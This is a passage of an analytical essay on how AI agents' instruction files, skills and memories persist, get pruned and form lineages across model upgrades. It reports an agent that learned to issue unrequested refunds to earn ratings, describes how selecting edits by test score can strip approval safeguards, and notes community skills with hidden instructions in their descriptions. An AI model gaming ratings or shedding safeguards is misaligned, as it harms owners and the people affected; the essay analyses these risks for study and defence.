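This gives a deletion chance of 5.8% at *a* = 1 and 0.8% at *a* = 10. The chance of surviving every change is the product of 1 − *h*(*a*) over all *a*, about 0.745, so without mass rewrites roughly three quarters of instructions would stay forever. If the chance of deletion were a constant 3% per change, fewer than 5% would remain after 100 changes.

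Chakrabarti thinks old instructions survive because people forget why they are there and then don't dare to remove them. In support of this, authors deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people did. Old instructions might instead survive because they are good and the bad ones were deleted early, but when Chakrabarti tested a model in which some instructions are more fragile than others, it fitted the data worse than a constant chance of deletion. The data don't show whether the old instructions still helped, so an instruction's age is poor evidence of its value.

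Chakrabarti measured age in changes to the file and didn't compare the periods before and after a model release, so the figures can't show whether upgrades prompt owners to prune it.

Some outdated lines remain in instruction files. In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) searched these files for names of functions, files and other code elements that existed when the instruction file was created but had since disappeared from the code. They found potentially stale references in 23.0% of 356 repositories, with a median of one per affected repository. One of them checked 50 of these references by hand and found that only 32 were actually stale. But the method also misses references added after the file was created, so they treat the 23.0% as a rough indication.

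People can edit a file without checking the rest of it. Mehtiyev and colleagues gave agents three stale lines that had survived 2, 13 and 4 later edits of the files containing them, and the agents often followed them.

### Tests on separate tasks

SkillOpt keeps an edit only if it raises a particular model's score on separate tasks. An edit that meets this rule can still harm another model. For example, a skill fitted to GPT-5.5 made GPT-5.4 mini worse at household tasks.

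The rule also keeps useless text. Suppose an upgrade makes a step in the catalogue skill unnecessary but harmless. Deleting the step wouldn't improve the score, so the rule would reject the deletion. The owner could accept any deletion that doesn't lower the score, but would then also lose lines that the tests never exercise, possibly including Entry 6, which bans writing to the live database.

The *SkillAdam* method uses a weaker check. It tests each edit on the same batch of tasks that prompted the edit, so an edit can pass even if it helps only on those tasks.

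### Leaving out one lesson at a time

*Harness Design Moves, Not Shrinks* (Bob, 2026) describes another filter. Bob is an AI agent with a blog, and its harness has run more than 1,000 sessions. The harness adds short lessons to the input, such as "always use absolute paths". A leave-one-out analysis compares outcomes with and without each lesson to estimate how much the lesson helps.

A method called Thompson sampling then selects which lessons to use. In general, it keeps a range of plausible values for each option's benefit, draws one value at random from each range and favours the options with the highest draws. Lessons that seem to help are therefore used more often, while uncertain ones are still tried occasionally. An unhelpful lesson can stay in storage while reaching the model less and less often. The post doesn't report how well this works.

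Leave-one-out comparison can fail when two entries do the same thing. Suppose two notes both contain an instruction to ignore failures of the reminder test. If the owner removes either one, B still follows the other, so each note looks harmless and both stay. If two useful entries do the same thing, each looks unnecessary, but deleting both does damage.

The only sure way to find such cases is to test every combination. With ten entries there are 1,024 combinations, and with 39, the median in Chakrabarti's sample, there are about 550 billion. An owner who knows why an entry was added can instead check whether the reason still applies.

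### Owners who delete and start again

Vonk (2026) reports in *Delete your CLAUDE.md every six months* that Boris Cherny, who built Claude Code, advised an audience in July to delete their instruction files, skills and hooks twice a year. For each new model, Cherny's team deletes Claude Code's system prompt, uses the product for real work and restores a line only after the model has failed repeatedly without it. The team cut the prompt by 80% this way.

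Such a purge favours lines that prevent frequent, visible failures. The owner would restore entry 3 within a day, because the tests fail whenever the fake barcode scanner isn't running, but might restore entry 6 only after an accident. If a faulty release of the harness causes the repeated failures, the owner may also add a line to work around them, and that line may stay for months after a fix makes it useless.

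Chakrabarti studied 11 projects in which mass rewrites had cut the average instruction file from 111 instructions to 27. On tasks reconstructed from the projects' histories, agents met 42.1% of the requirements with the old files and 37.5% with the new ones. They met 44.2% with old files that an agent had pruned using reconstructed reasons for the instructions, which removed only 17.1% of them. The test was small and used language models as judges, and the rewrites weren't tied to model upgrades, so it doesn't settle whether Cherny's advice is right for a new model.

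Vonk had never removed a line from a project file in 19 commits, but didn't want to delete everything. Vonk's compromise is to keep facts about the project, remove all corrections of the model's behaviour, work for a week, and then restore only the corrections for mistakes the model keeps making.

Addy Osmani, a developer who maintains a collection of skills, writes in *Audit your Agent files* (2026) that he runs Claude Code's `/doctor` command every few weeks, reviews memory separately and asks whether each instruction is still worth keeping. He finds that many people are afraid to delete anything because quality might drop and they have no quick way to undo the change.

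An audit of this kind can miss a plainly worded false statement. The prompt audit that Anthropic later added to `/doctor` should leave facts about the environment alone. Entry 8, on version 2 of the mail service, looks like such a fact, so it would probably pass even after the provider shut version 2 down.

### Popular skills

People also get skills from public collections. If a collection ranks skills by total installations, anything that persuades people to install a skill, such as a good description or a well-known author, raises its rank. People install a skill before they know whether it helps, and the total doesn't fall when they stop using it. A skill that made up for a weakness of last year's models could therefore stay near the top even after newer models no longer have that weakness.

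Popularity doesn't show that a skill is safe, either. The O'Reilly article cites a study of 31,132 community skills in which 26.1% had at least one exploitable vulnerability. Some had hidden instructions in their descriptions, and others had scripts that could access more files than they needed. The study covers the skills on offer, and the popular ones may be safer or more dangerous than the rest.

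### How selecting for success can remove safeguards

A filter can make an agent less safe even without an attacker. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that improve themselves through experience and found that their safety could decline as they accumulated memories. In one example, a customer-service agent learns that refunds lead to good ratings and starts giving refunds to customers who haven't asked for them. The memory is accurate, but the ratings don't include the cost to the business.

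A safeguard is especially vulnerable to such a filter because it slightly hinders every task and only rarely prevents harm. Suppose the catalogue skill tells the agent to show the owner a preview and wait for approval. In 40 test runs, 36 succeed with this step and 38 without it, because twice nobody answers in time. Suppose also that without approval, one job in 500 publishes a borrower's phone number. There is a 92% chance that this won't happen in any of the 40 tests (0.998<sup>40</sup>). Even if it did, the tests would miss it because they check only that the catalogue appears. A rule that keeps whatever raises the score would delete the approval step, and the next model would inherit a skill with no sign of it. The success rate would not show this loss, just as it did not show the effects of the stale test command in Mehtiyev and colleagues' later experiment.

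There is less evidence that safeguards disappear when people do the deleting. In the edits that Shanto and colleagues analysed, developers added 116 security headings and removed 18. Paixão and colleagues found that the text on permissions and hard-to-reverse operations didn't shrink between the first and last releases of any of the five agents.

However, that may not reflect a deliberate effort to preserve safeguards. In the four agents with public code, developers gave a reason for 24 changes to this kind of text and cited safety for only two of them. Many projects also have few written safeguards to lose. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found security instructions in only 14.8% of the files they labelled.

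Chakrabarti recommends that a person approve automatic deletions and that safety-related instructions be exempt from them. For the tool library, a script that blocks publishing without approval would be even safer, because the approval step would no longer depend on a line in the skill.

### Whether anyone reads the files

It is easy to reply that all this is plain text, which anyone can open and correct, unlike a model's weights. But somebody has to look. Figures from four sources suggest that many owners rarely do. Xu and Wu cite a study of company repositories, and *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) reports on another large set of files. The table compares these with the two studies of public projects:

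| Source | What it covers | Never changed after creation |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and Wu (citing another study) | Files in 441 company repositories | 73.8% |
| *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* | 6,145 files | 58.5% |
| Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues | 2,303 files | 33% to 41%, depending on the agent |
| Zarzycki | About 6,000 popular, active projects | 18.2% |

The samples differ too much to combine into a single estimate. Zarzycki counted all of a project's main instructions together and included only projects with at least 1,000 stars on GitHub. Those projects probably get more attention than others, including a volunteer's tool library. Many of the 6,145 files were only a few months old and may still be edited.

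People review their files even less often than these figures suggest, because most edits add something, and the people making them may not read the rest. Some edits aren't made by people. In Zarzycki's sample, 24.5% of commits that touched instruction files carried the mark of an AI agent.

A reader who opens the file can see what an instruction requires, but often not why. Zarzycki found that 74.0% of directives gave no reason. Chakrabarti used a stricter test, searching for phrases such as "because" and "so that", and found them in only 0.9% of instructions.

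Instructions are easier to delete when the reasons for adding them are written down. In a controlled experiment, Chakrabarti had models maintain a set of instructions over 51 rounds, using vague complaints about the results. Without comments, the final set had 211.3% more instructions than a reference set. When the maintaining model could record in comments why it had added each instruction, the final set had only 1.4% more, and the results were equally good. The harness removed the comments before the working model read the instructions, so they didn't take up any of its context.

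The experiment used the same working model throughout, so it doesn't test an upgrade. But a reason should be at least as useful when the model changes. If entry 4 had carried the comment "model A rushes when its context fills up", the owner would have known at the first upgrade to check whether model B did the same.

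## Lineage: whether the files form a line of descent

Five models have worked on the tool library's program. The owner thinks of them as one agent that has served the library for years. A volunteer thinks there have been five agents, each later one reading the files left by the one before. The owner and the volunteer agree on all the facts about the files and the models. They disagree partly about descent, which we can examine step by step, and partly about what it takes to be the same agent.

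### Persistence, descent and heredity

Most of the terms we need come from the philosophy of biology. Griesemer (2000), in *Development, Culture, and the Units of Inheritance*, sorts the things organisms rely on by how each generation comes to have them. The sun persists, meaning that it goes on existing, whereas a turtle has to make a new nest from beach sand. An instruction file that nobody edits also persists. Every new model gets the same text, but no later version has come from an earlier one. Nearly three quarters of the files in the company repositories that Xu and Wu cite had not been edited.

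A lineage is a series of things linked by descent, meaning that each later thing comes from an earlier one. The philosopher David Hull took the term from the palaeontologist G. G. Simpson and applied it to objects of all kinds, according to Evolving Thoughts' *David Hull's Philosophy*. For Griesemer, "genealogy, not similarity" is the basis of evolutionary theory. Two libraries may both have a rule about running tests because the rule is obvious, in which case neither library's file descends from the other's. A file can also descend from another and keep almost none of its wording.

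Heredity is the extent to which differences among parents reappear among their offspring. Griesemer uses the word for a relation between parents and offspring that biologists measure by correlation. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, explains that parents and offspring only have to be more alike than individuals picked at random from the two generations. A new version of a file may therefore differ a good deal from the old one, as long as it is more like its own predecessor than like other projects' old files.

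The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) explains that a common measure of heredity is the slope of the line relating the offspring's trait to the parent's. In the example of the two libraries' dates, model A kept the day-first convention in 90% of the notes that had it and introduced it in 2% of the others, so the slope for one rewrite is 0.88. The slope would be 1 if copying were perfect and 0 if the old notes had no influence on the new ones. Over ten rewrites it falls to 0.28, which is weak heredity.

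### What a lineage needs and what evolution needs

The argument that agents' files form lineages, and that these lineages evolve, has four premises:

1. The state outlasts the weights.
2. Later state derives from earlier state.
3. Differences between states still produce differences in behaviour under the new model.
4. Some states leave more copies than others because of how they differ.

An agent's files form a lineage of texts, like manuscripts copied from one another, if they outlast the model's weights and later versions derive from earlier ones. Nothing would carry over to the new model if the files didn't outlast the weights, and a file that persisted without later versions deriving from it would have no descendants. The agent's way of working also descends only if differences in the text keep affecting what the agent does. Some versions don't need to be copied more than others, since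 a family in which everyone has one child is still a lineage.

Evolution by natural selection needs the unequal copying as well. In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) put Darwin's theory into three principles: individuals differ, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to future generations. Godfrey-Smith objects that the third principle is too strong. If tall individuals have more offspring this year and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller even if height no longer affects reproductive success. So only the trait has to be heritable, as in a later formulation by Lewontin.

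An agent's instruction files, skills and memory are designed to be kept when its model is replaced. When somebody edits a file instead of starting again, the new version derives from the old one, and Git records which version each new one came from. Only an experiment can show whether differences in behaviour survive a change of model.

### Two states and two models

The smallest useful experiment has two states and two models, and each model works with each state. Goyal and Ray's exchange of notes between Llama and Qwen has this form. These are the scores again, with averages added:

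| Reader | Llama's notes | Qwen's notes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.376 | 0.475 | 0.4255 |
| Qwen | 0.339 | 0.472 | 0.4055 |
| Average | 0.3575 | 0.4735 | 0.4155 |

We can split each score into the overall average, an effect of the writer, an effect of the reader, and a remainder for the particular pairing:

- The writers' averages differ by 0.116, so each lies 0.058 from the overall average.
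- The readers' averages differ by 0.020, so each lies 0.010 from it.
- The remainder is (0.376 + 0.472 − 0.475 − 0.339)/4 = 0.0085. It is positive because the models did slightly better with their own notes than the other two effects would predict.

Statisticians compare such effects by their squares, because the squares add up to the total variation. The writer accounts for 95% of the variation (0.003364 of 0.003536), the reader for 3% (0.000100) and the pairing for 2% (0.000072). The gap between the two sets of notes remained when the reader changed, at 0.099 with Llama and 0.133 with Qwen.

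The fixed-schema records give the opposite result. Llama scored 0.846 with its own records and 0.845 with Qwen's, and Qwen scored 0.988 with either set. Average scores differ by 0.143 between the two readers and by less than 0.001 between the two writers, so which model reads the records accounts for more than 99.9% of the variation.

A state can be highly portable and still carry no trace of the model that wrote it. The format that transferred best shows no inheritance from the writer because both models had recorded the same histories. The schema left them so little freedom that their records were almost equally good, so there was no difference between the writers to pass on. If the two sets of records had described different projects, each would have carried its own project's facts to the new reader.

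The 95% figure is for two particular models and may not hold for others. The reader's share would be larger if the readers differed more in ability. In Huang and colleagues' experiment with newer models, replacing the reader changed accuracy several times as much as replacing the writer.

### From facts to dispositions

The notes experiment is also limited because it measures only recall of facts. When the owner of the tool library says the agent is "the same as ever", they also mean that it still asks before adding a dependency, leaves the fee code alone and keeps its explanations short. These are dispositions, or tendencies to act in a certain way in a given kind of situation. Two models can both correctly report that the owner turned down a rewrite, and one of them can still start rewriting.

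Two experiments described earlier come closer to measuring dispositions. Xu and Wu's agents ran on two unrelated models and nearly always followed the convention in their instruction file, so files that specify different conventions would lead either model to write different code. Menon and colleagues' results suggest that a tendency can also pass from one model to another through a record of past actions, but that some models don't adopt it when they read the record. Neither experiment tracked stored state that models had kept revising over a long period.

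A better test would start from two projects whose files have developed separately under model A. Suppose that with the first project's files, A asks before adding a dependency in 90% of trials, and with the second project's files in 20%. Model B then does the same tasks with each set of files. To keep the projects themselves from influencing the result, all the trials use the same code. If *d*<sub>A</sub> and *d*<sub>B</sub> are the differences under the two models, the retained difference is

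*d*<sub>B</sub> / *d*<sub>A</sub>

If B asks in 70% of trials with one set of files and 50% with the other, the ratio is 20/70, or 29%. The upgrade has weakened the difference between the two lines but hasn't ended it. If B asks in 60% of trials with either set, the ratio is zero. The files would still descend word for word from their predecessors, but they would no longer pass on this habit.

None of the experiments on model changes reports this ratio for an old version and its successor, so the claim that differences in disposition survive an upgrade is plausible but largely untested.

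### Edited files, copied skills and branching notes

A project file that people and models have edited for years is the clearest case of a lineage. Most edits are small, so each version closely resembles the one before, and the project's history shows the whole lineage. If the owner deletes the file and writes a new one without looking at the old one, the lineage ends, even if the new file has the same name and does the same job.

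Pruning by the owner isn't enough to make the line evolve by natural selection. Godfrey-Smith imagines a population in which disease kills more individuals of type B than of type A, and none of them reproduce. The proportions change, which some definitions would count as evolution. Godfrey-Smith considers such culling part of natural selection but largely insufficient alone. Pruning an instruction file is similar, because it removes some entries but doesn't give the survivors more descendants.

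A skill that people copy into a thousand projects has descendants. The copies are identical at first, so there is nothing yet to select among. The line splits into branches when projects start adapting their copies. If the projects all load the skill from one shared folder instead, it has a thousand users but has not reproduced.

A copied skill fits Richard Dawkins's idea of a replicator, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". Dawkins looks for long life, many copies and accurate copying, and a text file can have all three. Griesemer's idea of reproduction is stricter because it requires some parts of the offspring to have once been parts of the parent. A dividing cell meets this condition, but a photocopy of a painting and a copied file do not.

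Griesemer's condition has a practical consequence. A dividing cell passes on working machinery, whereas a photocopier, which is much more complicated than the page it copies, has to supply all the machinery itself. A skill is like the page in that it depends on a model that can interpret it and a harness that can run its scripts. Even an intact skill can therefore be useless to the model that receives it.

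Whether copied skills evolve depends on why some spread further than others. Hull used the term "interactor" for the thing that interacts with the environment and so makes copying unequal (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* gives the full definition). If owners copy a skill after seeing an agent do good work with it, the interactor is the working agent, made up of the model, the harness and the skill. An upgrade replaces most of the interactor but leaves the skill's text unchanged, so a skill that spread because it helped last year's model may not help this year's. If people install the skill because they like its description, selection acts on the description, and the procedure is copied with it.

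Selection doesn't require accurate copying. Suppose new tool libraries copy their notes from old ones, and for some reason copy notes with the day-first convention twice as often. Model A then rewrites every copy, with the same tendencies as before. If *q*<sub>*n*</sub> is the share of notes with this convention after *n* rounds,

*q*<sub>*n*+1</sub> = 0.02 + 0.88 × 2*q*<sub>*n*</sub> / (1 + *q*<sub>*n*</sub>)

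Unequal copying can keep a convention common even though the model that rewrites the notes tends to remove it. If half the notes start with the convention, copying raises the share to 67% and rewriting then lowers it to 61%. Over many rounds, the share settles at about 80%, compared with 17% when libraries copy both kinds of note equally often.

There is little evidence so far that instruction files spread this way. Zarzycki found that popular projects had few paragraphs in common. Methods like SkillOpt come closer, because they keep each edit that passes the test and build on it. This is a form of selection, though the population is very small and a test replaces competition for survival.

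*Two branches of one memory* form if a library in the next town copies the notes and both libraries keep adding to their own copies. Each branch is a lineage, and the two share an ancestor. The branches stay different if the models add to them carefully, but full rewrites by the same model would tend to make them more alike. An owner can also merge the branches, which gives the merged notes two parents. The history is then a network rather than a tree, so the lines are harder to count, but the descent is still real.

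*A file that the new model would have written anyway* is harder to judge. Suppose A's instruction file states where the table definitions are and which command runs the tests. B could have found both in the code and might have written almost the same lines. The current file still descends from A's, because its text came from there, but the resemblance between them is poor evidence of heredity. The biologist John Endler, whom Godfrey-Smith quotes, requires the relation between parents and offspring to be partly independent of their common environment. Here both files share the project as their environment, and if the models come from one company, they may also have picked up the same habits in training.

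The owner can check for descent by asking B to write an instruction file from the code alone. Any line that also appears in A's file could have come from the code, so it doesn't show descent. Entry 7's rounding rule might appear in both files, but the owner's reason for turning down the rewrite wouldn't, because it isn't in the code. An agent that knows that reason must have got it from the notes or from a person.

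### Alpha and the question of sameness

*How I Persist* (May 2026) is a self-description by an agent called Alpha, written with its owner, Jeffery. According to the text, Alpha has existed across seven Claude models, from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4.7. This is about the strongest claim to continuity anyone has made for such files, and the text includes enough technical detail to compare the claim with the four premises.

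Alpha's memory is in a database with three parts. About 20,000 tokens of short cards are always in the system prompt. A diary lets one session leave a message for the next. The largest part is a store of 17,015 memories, with about 2.8 million tokens in all. When Jeffery sends a message, a small helper model turns it into a few search queries, and the harness puts the best matches, usually three to six memories, next to the message before Claude receives it. The model doesn't decide whether to search. The text writes the agent as

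*A* = *θ* + *C*<sub>0</sub> + *M*(*I*)

where *C*<sub>0</sub> is the part of the context that is always present, and *M*(*I*) is whatever the memory returns for the input *I*. The aim is "continuity, not learning", so the design is supposed to keep Alpha recognisable and doesn't try to make it better at tasks.

The state has outlasted several sets of weights. Later state derives from earlier state, since the model writes new memories in each session with old ones in its context. There is only one Alpha, so it has no rivals that could leave more or fewer copies, and natural selection doesn't apply.

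It is unclear whether the memories make Alpha behave in a distinctive way under each new model. The text reports that after the change from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 Alpha was "a little smarter, a little stiffer maybe, but the same person", and that the system still answers yes when Jeffery asks, "are you still you?" This answer is weak evidence, because a new model prompted with Alpha's name and a page of Alpha's memories would probably say yes even if the memories were invented. The text also acknowledges that, from the inside, Alpha can't easily distinguish thoughts prompted by the message from facts about itself.

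Jeffery's impression is better evidence, since he has talked to all seven versions, but he knows which agent he is talking to. He could try a blind test. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 would each answer the same messages twice, once with Alpha's memories and once with those of another long-running agent, and somebody who knows Alpha well would try to pick out Alpha's answers. Names and private facts would have to be removed so that the judge couldn't rely on them. If the judge recognised Alpha under both models, Alpha's manner would have survived the change of model along with the facts in its memories.

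Even a good result wouldn't prove that it is the same agent. Suppose Jeffery copies the database and runs two Alphas, which talk to different people and acquire different memories. Both descend from the original. If both were also the same agent as the original, they would have to be the same agent as each other, and by now they aren't. Descent and sameness must therefore be different relations, since only a line of descent can split.

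The tool library's owner and volunteer can therefore both be partly right, because the files may well form one lineage, as the owner assumes, and the volunteer can still count five agents. People often settle such questions by convention, as when an orchestra keeps its name after all the original players have left. The convention may be useful, but the owner can't predict from it whether B will ask before adding a dependency.

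### Letta's thesis

Letta writes in an essay, "The weights are temporary; the learned context is what persists," and *How I Persist* repeats the line almost word for word. Letta calls memories in text "model-agnostic" and expects agents to pass them on through many generations of models, until the memories are worth more than the weights. Whatever an agent has learned in its weights is lost when its owner moves to a new model.

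This is correct about storage, but as a claim about what an agent can do, it should be read alongside the results on portability. Gemini, for instance, did far worse at spreadsheets with a small model's skill than with no skill at all.

The thesis is also in tension with Letta's definition of an agent as the pair (*θ*, *C*). Under that definition, a new *θ* gives a new agent, however much of the old *C* it receives. The thesis makes more sense as a claim about lineage, in which each agent is a new pair that inherits the learned context of the one before.

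Letta also predicts that developers will eventually train models on what agents have written down, so that memories become part of the weights. Deleting the file would then no longer remove what the model had learned from it.

### Models that descend and files they inherit

A different view is that the models form the line of descent, and the files are part of each new model's environment. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, gives this view a formal basis, although the paper isn't about instruction files. It treats a whole trained model as the organism. Reproduction is fine-tuning, training on a parent model's outputs, or building the next generation. Mutations are changes to the architecture, the data or the training method. What the model learns during a single training run counts as development, like the growth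 of an animal.

Under these definitions, a population of models is Darwinian if four conditions hold:

- New models inherit a substantial part of their structure from older ones. This can be the weights, but also the architecture, the training recipe or the data.
- The lines differ in their encodings, meaning which states of the world a model keeps apart and which it treats as the same.
- Models that do well in use are more likely to become the basis of further models.
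- Success depends on how the whole model performs across the relevant tasks.

The usual equations of population biology apply under some stronger assumptions, for instance that a model's success doesn't depend on how common its rivals are. Selection then favours models that draw the distinctions their tasks require. Dalla Riva found a weak but persistent effect of this kind in an experiment with tiny models, but warns that the assumptions suit such experiments better than they suit the market for commercial models.

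One of Dalla Riva's results is that adding text to the context can't enlarge the set of distinctions that a model with fixed weights can make across all possible contexts. This is true almost by definition, because the set already covers every context. The weights therefore set the limits, and a file only selects among the things the model could already do. That selection still matters a great deal to an owner. For example, B could round fees down or to the nearest ten pence, and it rounds them down because of entry 7.

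Biologists have had a similar argument about burrows. Some animals use the same burrow generation after generation, and its features affect each generation without passing through the animals' DNA. Sterelny, Smith and Dickison would count such a burrow as a replicator, while Dawkins treats it as an effect of the genes for digging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that both views can describe the same cases, and that they differ mainly in how easily they do so.

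The same may be true of models and files. A file is part of the new model's environment, but it can also have ancestors of its own. The more useful description depends on what one wants to explain. If B handles errors better than A did in every project, the line of models explains the difference. If B rounds down in one project and to the nearest ten pence in another, the difference comes from the files. The balance can shift with the format. In the crossed design, nearly all the variation followed the state when it was kept as notes, and the reader when it was kept as fixed-schema records.

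The two lines can also affect each other. Dalla Riva notes that text written by models ends up in the training data of later ones. A public instruction file may therefore influence a future model twice, first during training and again when the model opens the project.

### The maintainer and the lasting artifact

The human maintainer may have the best claim of all. The tool library's owner wrote most of the ten entries, chose every model, and would write entry 7 again if the file disappeared. In *How I Persist*, Jeffery, the helper model and the program that searches the memories all stayed when the model changed, although the text claims that "the only thing that holds across the seam is the corpus", meaning the stored text. By the text's own account, most changes to the design came from Jeffery. Griesemer counts the repair staff among the things a photocopy depends on, and an agent's files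 also depend on the people who maintain them.

To separate the owner's influence from that of the files, we can imagine removing one of them. If the owner leaves and the files stay, does the next owner's agent still work in the old way? If the files are lost and the owner stays, how much comes back? Entry 7 would return within a week of the first wrong fee. The skill for publishing the catalogue might not, because A wrote it and the owner may never have read it. Whether an entry is passed on therefore depends mainly on the owner's memory in some cases and on the file in others.

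The simulation in *TerraLingua* shows that texts can form long lines of descent without human maintainers. Its agents live on a grid, where they look for food, have offspring and die after at most 100 time steps. Each agent's private memory holds at most 250 tokens, but agents can also leave artifacts, which are short texts that other agents can read, change or destroy and that can last indefinitely. In the standard version, a population survived for 1,671 steps on average, far longer than any of its members.

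A separate model traced each artifact's ancestry using what its maker had been able to see. It counted an earlier artifact as a parent if the new one reused it, changed it or referred to it directly. In the standard version, the longest line was 175 artifacts deep on average. One family began with notes about first meetings and proposals to cooperate, and developed into a formal protocol for sharing energy and a master plan that drew on other agents' food maps.

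When agents could create artifacts but not see existing ones, the lines stayed shallow, although these populations survived longest, at 2,251 steps on average. So the long lines depended on access to earlier texts, not just on time. Communities also had their own artifacts. On average, 41% of a community's members read a given artifact, compared with 6% of outsiders. This kind of separation allows lines to stay different.

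A model judged which artifacts descended from which, and it might have mistaken similarity for influence. More importantly for upgrades, every agent in the simulation ran on the same weights. The artifacts outlasted the agents that made them, and later ones derived from earlier ones, but no new model ever took them over. The simulation is evidence that texts can form a line of descent without a human passing them on, but it can't show whether such a line would keep its character under a different model.

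### Whether the inheritance is Lamarckian

Writers on self-improving agents sometimes call this kind of inheritance Lamarckian. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses the word for acquired changes that agents pass on. It comes from the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who is associated with the idea that organisms pass on what they acquire during their lives. The standard picture in biology, named after August Weismann, rules this out. Germ cells produce both the body and the next generation's germ cells, and changes to the body don't get back into the germ cells.

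The label fits in one respect. Model A learned during its work that the tests need a fake barcode scanner, the fact went into the file, and B had it from the first day. But the label suggests a parent and a child, and B isn't A's child in the relevant sense. B's weights come from its developer's training, and A's work in the tool library didn't change even A's own weights. If the file is what descends, the comparison fails for a different reason. An edit to the file directly changes what gets copied, so there is no separate body whose changes would have to be transferred into it.

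Godfrey-Smith argues that natural selection can act on directed variation, even on changes that are improvements from the start, though selection then explains less of the result. Using "Lamarckian" as the opposite of "Darwinian", as people also do, is therefore misleading here. When an agent corrects a skill because it has seen the skill fail, and a test then keeps one of three corrected versions, the correction explains most of the improvement and selection explains the rest.

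How much selection has left to do depends on how good the agent's corrections are, and many aren't good. The skills that agents wrote for SkillsBench lowered their success rates, and claims in rewritten notes tend to become more certain than the evidence supports. An agent passes on these skills and notes as readily as the fact about the barcode scanner. "Acquired" describes where such changes come from and doesn't imply that they are improvements.
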